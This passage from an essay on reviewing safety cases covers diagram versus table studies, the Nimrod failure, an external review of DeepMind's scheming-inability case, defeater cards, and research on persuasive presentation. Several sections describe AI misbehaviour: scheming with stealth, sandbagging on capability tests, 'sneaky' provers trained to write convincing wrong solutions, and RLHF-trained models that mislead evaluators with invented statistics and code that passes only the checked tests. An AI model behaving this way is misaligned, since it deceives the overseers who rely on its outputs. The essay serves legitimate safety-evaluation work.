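Labunets and colleagues explain the result with a question about the worst harm a cyber criminal could do to confidential data. In their example table, "Cyber criminal" appears in four rows, so a reader can find each one and read across it. In the diagram, the cyber criminal appears once, with branching paths, and a reader who follows one path to its end can easily forget the others. The researchers expect diagrams to do better on questions that readers can't answer just by finding entries and reading across rows, but they haven't tested this.

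Some of the table's advantage comes from its words rather than its layout. Among the professionals, replacing icons with labels closed half the gap in recall, although the improvement was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Five of the 12 questions for the diagram groups mistakenly used the table's terms, so the researchers discarded all participants' answers to those questions.

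Other comparisons of text and diagrams have had less clear results. *An Empirical Study on the Comprehensibility of Graphical Security Risk Models* (Volden-Freberg and Erdogan, 2019) found that people understood written and graphical notes on a threat diagram equally well, but spent 23% less time per task with the graphical ones. In *Text vs. graphs in argument analysis* (2021), 20 people analyzed political debates with a text editor and a graph editor, and each editor had advantages. *On the Visualisation of Argumentation Graphs to Support Text Interpretation* (2023) reports that graphs of arguments were rated better than ordinary text on most measures of user experience and on perceived workload, though such ratings are weak evidence of accuracy.

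### Looking for hazards and defects

Searching for hazards is closer to a safety reviewer's work than answering those questions, none of which involved finding anything wrong. For *An Empirical Evaluation about Using Models to Improve Preliminary Safety Analysis* (2020), Vilela asked 12 computer engineering students how a train-scheduling function could lead to accidents. Six had a numbered list of the function's steps and exceptions, and the other six had a process diagram of it.

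The diagram group reported an average of about 11.8 hazards per person, 69% more than the text group's 7.0, but with six people in each group the difference was not statistically significant. Vilela also had no list of the real hazards, so a longer list might only mean that someone wrote down more ideas. Four people in the diagram group thought of a derailment, compared with two in the text group. Only the text group thought of a train hitting a maintenance crew, and its list of exceptions happened to mention maintenance.

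Labunets and colleagues summarize a larger series of experiments by Stålhane and Sindre that supports the same conclusion. Text helped people find threats involving the system's functions and its users' behavior, while diagrams of the messages between components helped them find threats in its internal workings. People seem to find more problems in the aspects of a system that the format emphasizes.

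In *Examining the Effects of Layout and Working Memory on UML Class Diagram Defect Identification*, Sharif, Park and colleagues planted defects and gave 89 students diagrams of two real programs, Doxygen and Qt, to compare with written requirements. One layout grouped related parts, and the other kept the lines short and tidy. For each program, the students checked five sets of items and marked each set "match" or "defect".

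Students averaged 3.54 out of 5 on Doxygen with the grouped layout and 3.26 with the tidy one. On Qt, they averaged 2.58 and 2.46. Neither difference was significant. Tossing a coin would average 2.5, and always answering "defect" would score 4, because four of the five sets for each program contained one. The students approved sets too often, as did many of the participants who judged specifications. The researchers had also told the students which items to check, so the layout could help less with searching.

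The kind of defect may affect detection more than the layout does. Sharif and colleagues cite an experiment by Lange and Chaudron with 111 master's students, in which 96% noticed that a class was missing from one of the diagrams, but only 10% noticed that a class had more than one definition. The second defect resembles the bare E in the reward proof.

### Noticing a missing reason

A reviewer of a safety case does several of these tasks. Finding the evidence for a claim is a lookup task, for which the experiments support using a table with clear headings. To find which claims would lose their support if a fault analysis were wrong, she has to follow a chain of reasons that may branch. A diagram may help with that, but she might also follow one branch and forget the others, as some readers of the risk diagrams probably did.

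Noticing that a reason is absent is a different task again, because she has nothing to look up or follow. A layout can help by giving the reason its own place. The reward proof could appear in a safety case like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Why the evidence supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The chosen policy loses at most 2ε of true reward | On the training states, the average error of the learned reward is at most ε | |

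The author can't truthfully fill the last cell of the table, because nothing connects the average error on the training states to the error on the states the policy reaches. In a Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) diagram, she could draw a line from the evidence to the claim, and the argument would look complete.

An empty cell reveals a missing warrant only if warrants have their own column. Heavner and Holloway's table puts warrants, evidence, context and assumptions together under "Argument", so a row without a warrant still looks full. Several of their rows contain only a phrase such as "By examining evidence for SIL2" (a safety integrity level), and an author could fill the empty cell above with a similar phrase. Even a well-designed table can't reveal a hazard that nobody has listed, because it has no row for that hazard.

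## How reviewers find flaws in a safety case

BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team spent nearly four years on the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft, but missed the main dangers. The company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The safety case cost more than £400,000, according to the extracts in the London Review of Books' *normalisation of deviance*. On 2 September 2006, about eighteen months after it was finished, a Nimrod caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the report of the official inquiry, calls the safety case "riddled with errors".

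Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the inquiry's explanation that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and that writing the safety case became a paperwork exercise. This is an example of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, the Ministry of Defence then accepted the incomplete document with little review or challenge. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes Haddon-Cave's conclusion that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the accident.

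Even a conscientious reviewer may have trouble finding the argument in a safety case. One for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) repeat the GSN standard's warning about the "industrial archaeology" of digging out the argument. Reviewers who have to do this may end up commenting on the presentation instead of the reasoning. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* lists six principles for safety cases after Nimrod, most of them about readability: succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite.

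### Two reviewers, different fallacies

The 45 fallacies that Graydon cites come from a study by Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006). Two members of the team separately read three industrial safety cases, marked any reasoning they thought was faulty, and then agreed on which marks were justified.

One safety case, for reducing the vertical separation between aircraft over Europe, includes the claim that there is enough evidence that the design of the flight crew training is valid. Only one of the four premises under this claim is about validity. The other three state that various parts of the training have been specified. Another safety case bases the claim that European airspace as a whole is safe on the safety of each region, but doesn't cover handovers of aircraft between controllers in adjacent regions. Both reviewers noticed this omission, but they rarely agreed so closely.

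| Safety case | Found by A | Found by B | Found by both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer vertical spacing | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Radioactive waste store | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole European airspace | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

Only 8 of the 45 fallacies appear in both reviewers' notes. Some of the disagreement is superficial. The spacing case repeats one bad inference many times, and reviewer A marked only the first few instances while reviewer B marked them all. But each reviewer also marked two passages in that case for misleading language, and none of the passages were the same.

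The overlap gives a rough idea of how many fallacies both reviewers missed. In the airspace case, B found four of the ten fallacies that A found, which suggests that B finds about 40%. If the eight fallacies B found are 40% of the total, there are about 20, and both reviewers missed about six. This assumes that all the fallacies are equally easy to find. If some are harder, both reviewers will tend to miss the same ones, and the true total is probably higher.

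Both reviewers thought the radioactive waste case was the most convincing. They read that case as text, but read only the diagrams of the other two. The waste case may have been better argued, or its fallacies may have been harder to see in prose, but the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

*A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* sorts 33 kinds of fallacy into eight groups, so that a reviewer who meets a statistical argument, for example, knows which mistakes to look for. One entry, arguing from ignorance, applies when an author claims there is no evidence of further hazards but describes no search for them. The list omits wishful thinking because an author is unlikely to put it in writing. Yet wishful thinking seems to be much of what went wrong with the Nimrod, so a reviewer who checks only the written inferences could miss why an argument is incomplete. Greenwell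 and colleagues planned controlled trials to test whether the taxonomy makes reviewers more accurate, but the paper has no results from them.

### An outside review of DeepMind's safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argues that the model can't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend. The argument depends on two abilities. Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing, and situational awareness is knowledge of one's own nature and deployment, together with the ability to use it. In outline, the argument is:

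```
CLAIM: The model could not cause severe harm, even if misaligned
    CLAIM: To cause severe harm, it would need both top human-level
           stealth and basic situational awareness
        CLAIM: Humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm
        EVIDENCE: "Threat modelling and examples"
    CLAIM: The model lacks at least one of the two
        EVIDENCE: 5 tests of stealth, 11 of situational awareness
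```

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team of six reviewed that safety case. Each member worked about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in all. DeepMind clarified its main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft, but otherwise the team worked from published documents.

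After some background study, each member of the review team read the safety case alone and wrote down any doubts. The team then checked the scope, the terms and the logic. Two members each took one branch of the argument, went through every element, and criticized each other's findings. Others drew a model of the system, worked out how it could cause harm, and judged how strongly the tests supported the claims. Finally, the team wrote counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case fails to justify its conclusion.

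The reviewers praised DeepMind for making a clear claim, setting out its argument, releasing its tests and listing some of its own doubts. They consider the document more explicit than most public justifications for deploying a leading model, and a vaguer document would have given them much less to object to.

### Undefined terms and a missing system

DeepMind doesn't define "severe harm" in the safety case. Elsewhere, it describes severe harms as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and leaves the exact threshold to society. The reviewers had to define the term themselves as losses of more than $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident.

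The definition of severe harm determines which counterexamples count. The reviewers give two main examples against the claim that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses. In 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. Only the CrowdStrike failure is severe by the reviewers' own definition. Perhaps neither is by DeepMind's description, but the dispute would be about facts if DeepMind had stated a threshold.

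DeepMind could also reply that both incidents were accidents, whereas its argument is about sabotage. The reviewers argue that neither incident required exceptional stealth, only access to an important system and a failure of the usual checks. A saboteur with the same access might not need much stealth either.

The main claim is also worded differently in the text and the diagram. In the text, DeepMind repeatedly limits the argument to harm through scheming, and in the abstract it describes the models as "almost certainly incapable" of such harm. In the diagram, the claim is that the model "could not" cause severe harm, with no mention of scheming. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had chosen the broader wording on purpose, because it expected oversight to prevent severe harm of any kind. Still, someone who read only the diagram would think that the case covers human misuse and ordinary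 mistakes, for which it gives little or no argument.

The largest omission is a description of the system, which the diagram calls "AI model X in deployment Y". Like the single letters for points in the Bluetooth proof, these placeholders don't show what they include. The model could be the language model alone or combined with its tools, memory and monitoring. An "internal deployment" could be within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

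The reviewers therefore wrote their own system model with 11 components, including the software that assembles prompts, the memory, the gateway to tools, the safety monitors and the people who approve changes. By their account, DeepMind's tests cover only one of the 11, the language model. The others can supply abilities the language model lacks. If the model can't infer where it is running, its prompt or notes from an earlier session may contain that information. Software that chains the model's actions can combine steps that each look harmless into a harmful sequence. A reviewer who checked only DeepMind's inferences would find it hard to see these possibilities, because the argument doesn't include the other components.

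### Evidence without reasons

DeepMind attaches its evidence directly to its claims. For example, it cites the tests as evidence that the test tasks reflect the stealth a model would need for real scheming, but no argument in the diagram connects the tests to that claim. Heavner and Holloway describe this kind of missing warrant.

The reviewers found only about three distinct tests among the 11 for situational awareness, because nine of them all check whether the model notices that it can't finish a task without changing a configuration file.

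The number of independent results matters because evidence accumulates. For each result, the reviewers asked whether it would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unaware model fails a test 90% of the time and an aware one fails it 60% of the time because it lacks some other skill. Each failure then favors "unaware" by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5 to 1. Eleven independent failures would favor it by 1.5¹¹, or about 86 to 1, but three would favor it by only about 3.4 to 1.

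The reviewers considered numbers like these too subjective to publish. They concluded that the tests moderately support the claim that the model doesn't show these behaviors on these tasks, and weakly support the claim that it lacks the abilities in deployment. The two reviewers who did this work found that it made them examine the evidence from several angles, but they didn't find the resulting judgments directly useful.

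The reviewers also looked for the "threat modelling and examples" behind the claim about human oversight. They found no formal threat modelling or worked examples for this claim, though DeepMind describes three kinds of sabotage elsewhere, which the reviewers call a useful but informal starting point. The closest they found was a short paragraph where DeepMind says that oversight of employees has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company. DeepMind infers that an AI under similar oversight would need top human-level stealth.

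This analogy needs three premises: that oversight has prevented severe harm by insiders, that companies will watch AI systems at least as closely as they watch employees, and that AI systems resemble people in the ways that matter for oversight. DeepMind itself lists doubts about the last two. The diagram shows a claim with evidence under it, and readers have to search the text to find out how weak that evidence is.

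The "expert consensus" label on the claim about situational awareness has a similar problem. DeepMind cites two sources for the claim that an AI needs situational awareness to cause severe harm. It doesn't mention that one of them also discusses alignment failures that don't require situational awareness, such as a model exploiting flaws in its reward. The reviewers could discover this only by reading the cited paper.

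Some of their other objections are less persuasive. They compared the diagram with official guidance for CAE, which discourages arguments of the form "the model lacks at least one of the two", and recommended that DeepMind show that the model lacks both abilities. But if severe harm requires both, lacking either one is enough to prevent it. The dispute is about whether severe harm does require both, and a reviewer who criticizes the form of the argument may distract the author from that premise.

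### Counter-cases

A list of objections doesn't show how they fit together, so the team developed the most important ones into three counter-cases. In the first, they argue that the tests can't establish inability. A model might fail them deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. DeepMind acknowledges this but, according to the reviewers, does nothing to rule it out. This makes the tests of situational awareness partly circular, because they can be trusted only if the model isn't aware enough to fake a failure. The first counter-case contains six such arguments, and any one of them would be enough if it were strong.

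The second counter-case is about human oversight. AI systems can work faster than people and produce more output than anyone can review. In one of DeepMind's own tests, models swayed human decisions between 35% and 56% of the time without detection. In the third counter-case, the reviewers argue that safety-critical industries always require evidence about the company's processes and safety culture as well as product tests. That objection would apply to any AI safety case that consists of test results, however well written.

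Barrett and colleagues claim only that DeepMind hasn't justified its conclusion, not that Gemini will cause severe harm. They also judged the document by the standards for a deployment decision, although they couldn't determine whether DeepMind had used it for one or published it as research, where a missing hazard log would be a much smaller fault.

### Free reading and structured review

The notes that Barrett and colleagues compiled from their first reading already contained many of the points that the structured review later developed, and everyone could see that the safety case was incomplete. Team members with more experience of AI and safety work noticed more problems. If the team had been in close contact with DeepMind, it could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information.

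The structured work added detail that a first reading is unlikely to produce, such as the list of components and the count of distinct tests. But it also left things out. At the end of the project, the team returned to its first notes and found four significant points that the six-week structured review had not developed:

- DeepMind asks whether the model is able to scheme, not whether it tends to.
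- It treats the ability as all or nothing, although a model might have it in part.
- A model doesn't need stealth if the monitoring is ineffective.
- DeepMind calls the argument one about inability, but its reliance on human oversight makes it look like an argument about control.

These points are mostly about the approach as a whole, which a team that goes through an argument element by element can easily overlook.

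The comparison is informal. Barrett and colleagues don't publish their notes from the first reading or count how many problems each stage found. The same people did both stages, had studied the structured method a week before the first reading, and spent far longer on the structured stage. No second team spent four person-months reading without the method. Bloomfield developed the method, Assurance 2.0, with Rushby, so he had an interest in its success. Six informed people looking for faults might have found most of these problems without Assurance 2.0.

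### Writing doubts down

The reviewers recorded their objections as defeaters, which are doubts that, if true, would undermine a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference in a safety case. Yu and colleagues describe two kinds in the GSN standard. A rebutting defeater is a counter-argument with its own support, and an undercutting defeater is a further fact that weakens the argument. In the reward proof, the hundred-state example rebuts the claim that the loss is at most 2ε. The fact that the average covers only the training states undercuts the step from the assumption to the third bracket.

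Each defeater on DeepMind's case has a label that shows where it applies, so D1.1-2 is the second defeater on claim 1.1. The reviewers say DeepMind had already noted ten of the 20 defeaters on the published list, including that AI systems may act too fast for oversight and that the human scores used for comparison are few and noisy. Five of the ten new ones concern what prompts, memory, tools or other parts of the surrounding system might supply to the model, which suggests that DeepMind was better at questioning its stated claims than at noticing omissions.

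DeepMind left its ten doubts unresolved. It still expected the safety case to hold in the near future, but didn't estimate the remaining risks or explain why they were acceptable. A bare list of doubts doesn't prompt an author to do either.

Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, propose a form that does. They reviewed 46 papers, derived 16 requirements for documenting a defeater, and turned them into a card with questions about what, why, who, when, where and how. The card also has a status, such as open, mitigated or residual. A shortened card for the reward proof might read:

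| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Affected claim | The third bracket is at most ε |
| Defeater | The chosen policy may reach states where the learned reward is far too high |
| Underlying assumption | The policy will reach states that were rare in training |
| Severity | High: the main conclusion fails |
| Trigger | Choosing the policy that maximizes the learned reward |
| Mitigation | Collect ratings on the states that the new policy reaches |
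| Residual risk | The policy moves again after retraining |
| Status | Open |

The "residual risk" field stops the author from treating the mitigation as a complete answer. Gohar and colleagues found several defeaters in the literature that amount to "Unless it doesn't work", and the questions make such vague defeaters harder to write.

The main example is a drone that has to detect other aircraft while out of its pilot's sight. The safety argument assumes that combining several sensors makes detection more reliable. According to the card, the sensors sometimes disagree, and the drone then alternates between "avoid" and "ignore". The proposed remedy is to stop the camera from pointing too close to the sun. Not every drone model can do this, so some risk of missing an aircraft remains.

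The card is detailed enough for a reader to question it. Its rationale is that badly calibrated sensors make the errors worse, but keeping the camera away from the sun doesn't calibrate them. The card also reports delays of more than 1.5 seconds as violations of a 2-second limit, although a delay of 1.6 seconds would be within it. A reviewer could not have noticed either problem from a one-line defeater. Gohar and colleagues haven't yet tested the cards on users, so it isn't known whether reviewers find more flaws with them.

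### Defeaters and reviews written by AI

Writing defeaters by hand is slow, and several teams have asked language models to do it. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, analyze 171 defeaters that AI produced in an earlier study. The defeaters concern two industrial safety cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. Two experts had scored each defeater from 0 to 2 on whether it identified the flaw ("what"), the affected part of the argument ("where") and the reason the flaw matters ("why").

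The experts' agreement was poor. The table shows Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Component | Cruise control | Collider |
|---|---|---|
| What | 0.383 | 0.167 |
| Where | 0.442 | 0.329 |
| Why | −0.024 | 0.147 |

The negative figure overstates how much the experts disagreed. They gave the same score for "why" in 42 of 75 cases (56%), but both gave the top score so often that chance alone would produce about 57% agreement. Still, they agreed least on the reason, which an author needs most when deciding whether to act on an objection.

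Rohlinger and colleagues then trained software to score defeaters automatically. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.84 out of 1. But they trained it on defeaters that the experts had scored alike, which are probably easier to score. The software also rates only whether a defeater is specific and reasonable, not whether the safety case has the flaw.

Yu and colleagues asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash to review four whole safety and security cases, given as GSN arguments rewritten as structured text. Newer ones have long since replaced all four models. Each model reviewed each case five times for every combination of four review criteria and three kinds of instructions, which produced 960 reviews. One assessor rated the reviews for informativeness, coherence and usefulness, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

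Detailed instructions helped a lot, as they did for the AI reviewers of research papers. The average rating (lower is better) for DeepSeek-R1, the best model, improved from 2.92 with a short request to 1.95 with step-by-step instructions and an example. GPT-4o's improved from 3.59 to 2.49. The models also graded the safety cases, and agreed with one another about as often as they would by chance.

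Yu and colleagues had no complete list of the real flaws, so they couldn't measure recall or precision, but they did know about some structural faults. The models consistently found at least half of the duplicate labels but sometimes missed goals that the author had marked as undeveloped. The models also reported problems with supporting documents they had never received.

A small fault in the notation can lead a reviewer to raise a false alarm. In the safety case for a drug infusion pump, two different goals are labeled G3. The author hasn't developed the first, that the pump avoids giving too much of the drug. The second, that the pump avoids giving too little, has supporting evidence. Gemini flagged both as unsupported. Yu and colleagues attribute the false alarm to the duplicate label, which an author or a simple program could have corrected before the review.

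### Counting answered doubts

Once software can produce hundreds of defeaters, an author can easily answer many of them. Gohar and colleagues warn about "confidence-inflating" defeaters, which make an argument look well tested without testing it seriously. They also describe "defeater hacking", in which an author leaves out, misclassifies or selects doubts to make a safety case look robust.

An author could obscure a gap in the reward proof without writing anything false. She could record nineteen doubts about problems such as tired raters, software bugs and lost data, and answer them all well. A reader might find "19 of 19 resolved" reassuring, even though none of the doubts is about the states that the chosen policy reaches. The cards have a severity field, which would help a reviewer find the serious doubts first, but the author usually fills it in and can't rate a doubt that nobody has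 recorded.

The rules for accepting a safety case can make this worse. Barrett and colleagues write that a completed case should have no remaining defeaters, except for residual doubts whose risks somebody has assessed and accepted. An author under pressure to finish could comply by leaving out the doubts she can't answer. DeepMind's ten open doubts made up half of the reviewers' list. If a regulator penalized a company for publishing such doubts, it would probably receive fewer next time. It would be better for the regulator to ask the company why each open doubt is tolerable.

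Barrett and colleagues recommend that a reviewer write down the weakest parts of the argument before reading the author's assessment, so that it doesn't influence her. If the two lists are independent, their overlap can be used to estimate how many doubts appear on neither, as was done with the two reviewers of the airspace case. The 20 defeaters on DeepMind's safety case can't be used this way, because the reviewers read DeepMind's list before writing their own.

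## When presentation makes a flawed argument convincing

An author's own assessment of an argument can sway a reviewer. So can an equation, a well-known name or a fluent explanation, which may raise a reader's trust whether or not the argument is sound. This matters more when the author is rewarded for being convincing, as a language model is when developers train it on people's approval.

### A meaningless equation

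Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, asked 200 American adults with postgraduate degrees to rate the research in two published abstracts from 0 to 100. One abstract was about how foragers share food, and the other about how a criminal record affects job seekers. He added a sentence to one of the two, chosen at random, about a mathematical model of "sequential effects", with an equation adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract mentions sequential effects or anything the symbols could stand for.

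The table shows how much higher people rated the abstract with the equation than the one without it.

| Field of degree | People | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

The overall advantage is statistically significant but small compared with the standard deviation of the differences between each person's two ratings, which was 21 points. Experience reading research didn't help, since the effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100. Training in mathematics may have protected the first group, though Eriksson points out that he didn't test this.

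The participants gave their general impression of an abstract and hadn't been asked to look for mistakes. A mathematician refereeing a proof would probably notice an equation with undefined symbols. But many people who act on safety arguments are managers or officials, who may trust an argument more because it contains notation they can't check.

### Famous names and described pictures

Mathematicians respond to other things. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos, in *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments*, showed three arguments to 190 research mathematicians and 194 students. In the first, Timothy Gowers argues that the digits of π probably contain a million sevens in a row somewhere, because they behave like random digits. The second is a picture that J. E. Littlewood offered as the whole proof of a theorem about applying a function over and over. The third is a textbook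 proof about the size of the nth prime. For each argument, a random half of the participants learned who had written it. The mathematicians' average ratings, from 0% (not persuaded) to 100% (totally persuaded), were:

| Argument | Source hidden | Source shown |
|---|---|---|
| Gowers's argument about π | 36% | 46% |
| Littlewood's picture | 36% | 53% |
| Textbook proof | 82% | 80% |

The pattern held in two more experiments with other mathematicians, including one where they were told to use only the information in the argument. It also held when the researchers replaced the textbook proof with a harder one by George Pólya, which averaged 78.7% both with and without his name. The students gave the picture low ratings whoever had drawn it, often because a teacher had told them that a picture is not a proof.

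Inglis and Mejia-Ramos conclude that an author's name sways readers only if they are still unsure after reading the argument. This is fairly sensible because, as one participant explained, a reputable mathematician would presumably mention any contrary evidence he knew of. But a reviewer of a long safety argument will often still be unsure when she runs out of time. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos predict that names will also influence mathematicians' judgments of very difficult proofs, though they haven't tested this. Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2014) argue that some mathematicians sometimes become highly confident of a result because of who vouches for it, and that some aren't fully convinced by proofs they have read.

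In *On the persuasiveness of visual arguments in mathematics*, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos tested whether describing a picture in words makes it more persuasive. The picture supports Young's inequality, which compares the area of a rectangle with the areas beside and below a curve. Of the mathematicians who saw only the picture, 9 of 28 said it showed that the inequality was definitely true, compared with 19 of 28 who also saw a paragraph describing it. Among students, the figures were 2 of 24 and 13 of 34. Arrows pointing to the important parts of the picture were less persuasive than the paragraph, so directing attention doesn't fully explain the paragraph's effect.

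The researchers intended the paragraph to add no deductive support, but it includes a "therefore" and explains which integral equals which area, so some readers may reasonably have counted it as argument. The studies show that mathematicians' confidence can rise by 10 to 20 percentage points, or more, for reasons that have little to do with the mathematics. Neither study shows that a name or a description leads mathematicians to accept a false result, because the inequality and the theorems in the other study are true.

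### Hard-to-read type

If smooth presentation makes readers too trusting, making the text slightly harder to read might help. In 2007, Adam Alter and colleagues reported that people did better on trick questions printed in a faint or awkward font, supposedly because the effort made them think more carefully. One question gives the combined price of a bat and a ball, and people often answer it quickly and wrongly.

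The original experiment on whether a hard-to-read font helps people solve math problems had 40 participants. *Disfluent fonts don't help people solve math problems* (Meyer and Frederick, 2015) pooled it with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no benefit, whatever the participants' ability or the setting. Across more than 7,000 people, the average score was 1.43 out of 3 in the easy font and 1.42 in the hard one, according to The Learning Scientists' *The Elusive Effect of Font Disfluency on Problem Solving* (2016). The hard font's only effect was to slow people down slightly. *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems* (Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich, 2020) also found no benefit that depended on how good people are with numbers.

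Alter and colleagues also reported a benefit for judging whether conclusions follow from premises, a task closer to reviewing a proof. The original effect was 0.64 standard deviations, but a large replication project in 2018 measured it at −0.03, according to *Overcoming intuition*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications.

Two results are more favorable to hard-to-read fonts. Song and Schwarz, in *Fluency and the detection of misleading questions*, found that a hard font helped people notice that Noah, not Moses, took the animals onto the Ark. This is the font experiment closest to error detection, but it was tiny. According to *Replication of Study 1 by Song & Schwartz (2008, Social Cognition)*, 15 of 17 people in the original experiment missed the error and answered "two" in the easy font, compared with 8 of 15 in the hard one. In the replication, also small, 18 of 26 people with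 the hard font still answered "two". Korn, Ries and colleagues tested the framing effect, in which people choose differently when the same options are worded differently. They found no reliable benefit from a hard font in two studies, but it reduced the effect in a third, preregistered study of 732 people.

The general claim about hard-to-read fonts has failed, and the remaining evidence is too weak to justify using them for safety arguments. People still recommend them. *The study that just won't die* (Collins, 2025) quotes a new *Harvard Business Review* article that suggests using hard-to-read fonts to help people catch errors in AI transcriptions.

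### Training a model to write checkable solutions

A human author usually has only a rough idea of what will convince a reviewer. A language model in training can make thousands of attempts and receive a score for each, so it can learn what works in much more detail.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI first trained a model from the GPT-4 family only to get the right answers to grade-school math problems. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways, and they eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution, became slower and less accurate at judging whether the solutions were right. The decline was worst on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, where a reader's check would have been most useful.

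The researchers then added a reader to the training. They used two models, a large "prover" that writes solutions and a much smaller "verifier" that scores how convincing they are. Each round had two stages:

1. The verifier learned to give correct solutions higher scores than wrong ones, using solutions from the original prover and from earlier rounds.
2. The prover practiced two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earned reward for wrong solutions that convinced the verifier.

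The researchers then used the sneaky solutions to train the next verifier. After several rounds, people could judge the helpful solutions as easily as those from before training, and many more of the solutions were correct. Accuracy was still lower than when the researchers had trained for correct answers alone, a loss they call a "legibility tax". They note that a second model could rewrite the first one's reasoning for readers, which might reduce this loss.

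The sneaky role also improved. Its early solutions contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones tended to have a single small error in otherwise sound reasoning, such as an equation that doesn't match the words of the problem. People seemed to find the later errors harder to catch, but the evidence comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

In another version, the researchers removed the roles and rewarded the prover only for its score from the verifier. In the early rounds, the prover continued to optimize for this score until fewer than 20% of its solutions were correct, a possibility that the reward proof does not account for.

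The method has two requirements that a safety review may not meet. First, the verifier has to be the right size. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power made the training unstable, and one as large as the prover never became harder to fool, although better settings might have helped. Second, the trainers need an answer key to tell which solutions deserve the helpful reward, and nobody has one for whether a new AI system is safe.

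### Learning to convince people

Developers often have no answer key, so they train models on people's approval instead. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how this affects the people who judge the answers. The researchers trained small models, long since obsolete, either to answer questions about a long passage and argue for their answers, or to write programs. Hired evaluators judged outputs from before and after training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

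Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the share of correct outputs barely rose. The table shows how often evaluators approved incorrect outputs.

| Task | Source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | People's judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Chatbot users' general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Two simple tests per program | 29.6% | 47.9% |

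The evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they hadn't reduced their effort. When Wen and colleagues trained the models on actual correctness instead, the wrong outputs misled people far less often.

Training made the models convincing in opposite ways on the two tasks. On the questions, their arguments became easier to follow. Before training, a model might start by defending answer A and end by defending answer B, which evaluators noticed at once. Afterwards, it argued consistently for one answer and supported it with selected quotations or invented statistics. The programs became harder to follow, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions, so evaluators gave up reading them and ran a few tests instead. The wrong programs often passed those tests. In one example, the program written before training passed 58.3% of the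 full set of tests but failed at least one that the evaluator tried. The program written after training passed only 26.8% of the full set but every test the evaluator tried. Reviewers therefore can't treat clear or obscure writing as a sign that an argument is sound.

These numbers may not hold in other settings. The passages were about 5,000 tokens long, or well over 3,000 words, which is too much to read in three minutes, so evaluators had to rely on the model's account of them. For programs, the researchers had seen that evaluators usually try two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing two instead of using real human feedback. But a reviewer with a 500-page safety case also can't read everything, and an author who knows which parts the reviewer will check has the same advantage as these models.

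### Arguments too large to search

One response is to give the reviewer an equally capable assistant who looks for flaws. In AI debate, two AI systems argue about a question and a person judges them. The systems break the question into subclaims, pick one to dispute, and break that down further until the remaining claim is simple enough for the person to check. An honest debater should be able to steer the dispute towards the other side's mistake.

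*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports tests of this idea with people as debaters and judges. Dishonest debaters used several tricks, and the team changed the rules to stop them. To prevent evasion, each debater had to state separate claims that the other could challenge. To prevent ambiguity, a debater could question a saved copy of the opponent that didn't know which part of the argument was under dispute. The second rule would work well against the bare E in the reward proof. If one copy had to explain which states the assumption averages over and another had to explain the third bracket, their answers would conflict.

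Then the team found a trick that they couldn't stop, the obfuscated argument. It contains a mistake, and both debaters know that its conclusion is false, but neither knows where the mistake is. Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a huge number that is certainly not prime but whose factors the debaters don't know. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues:

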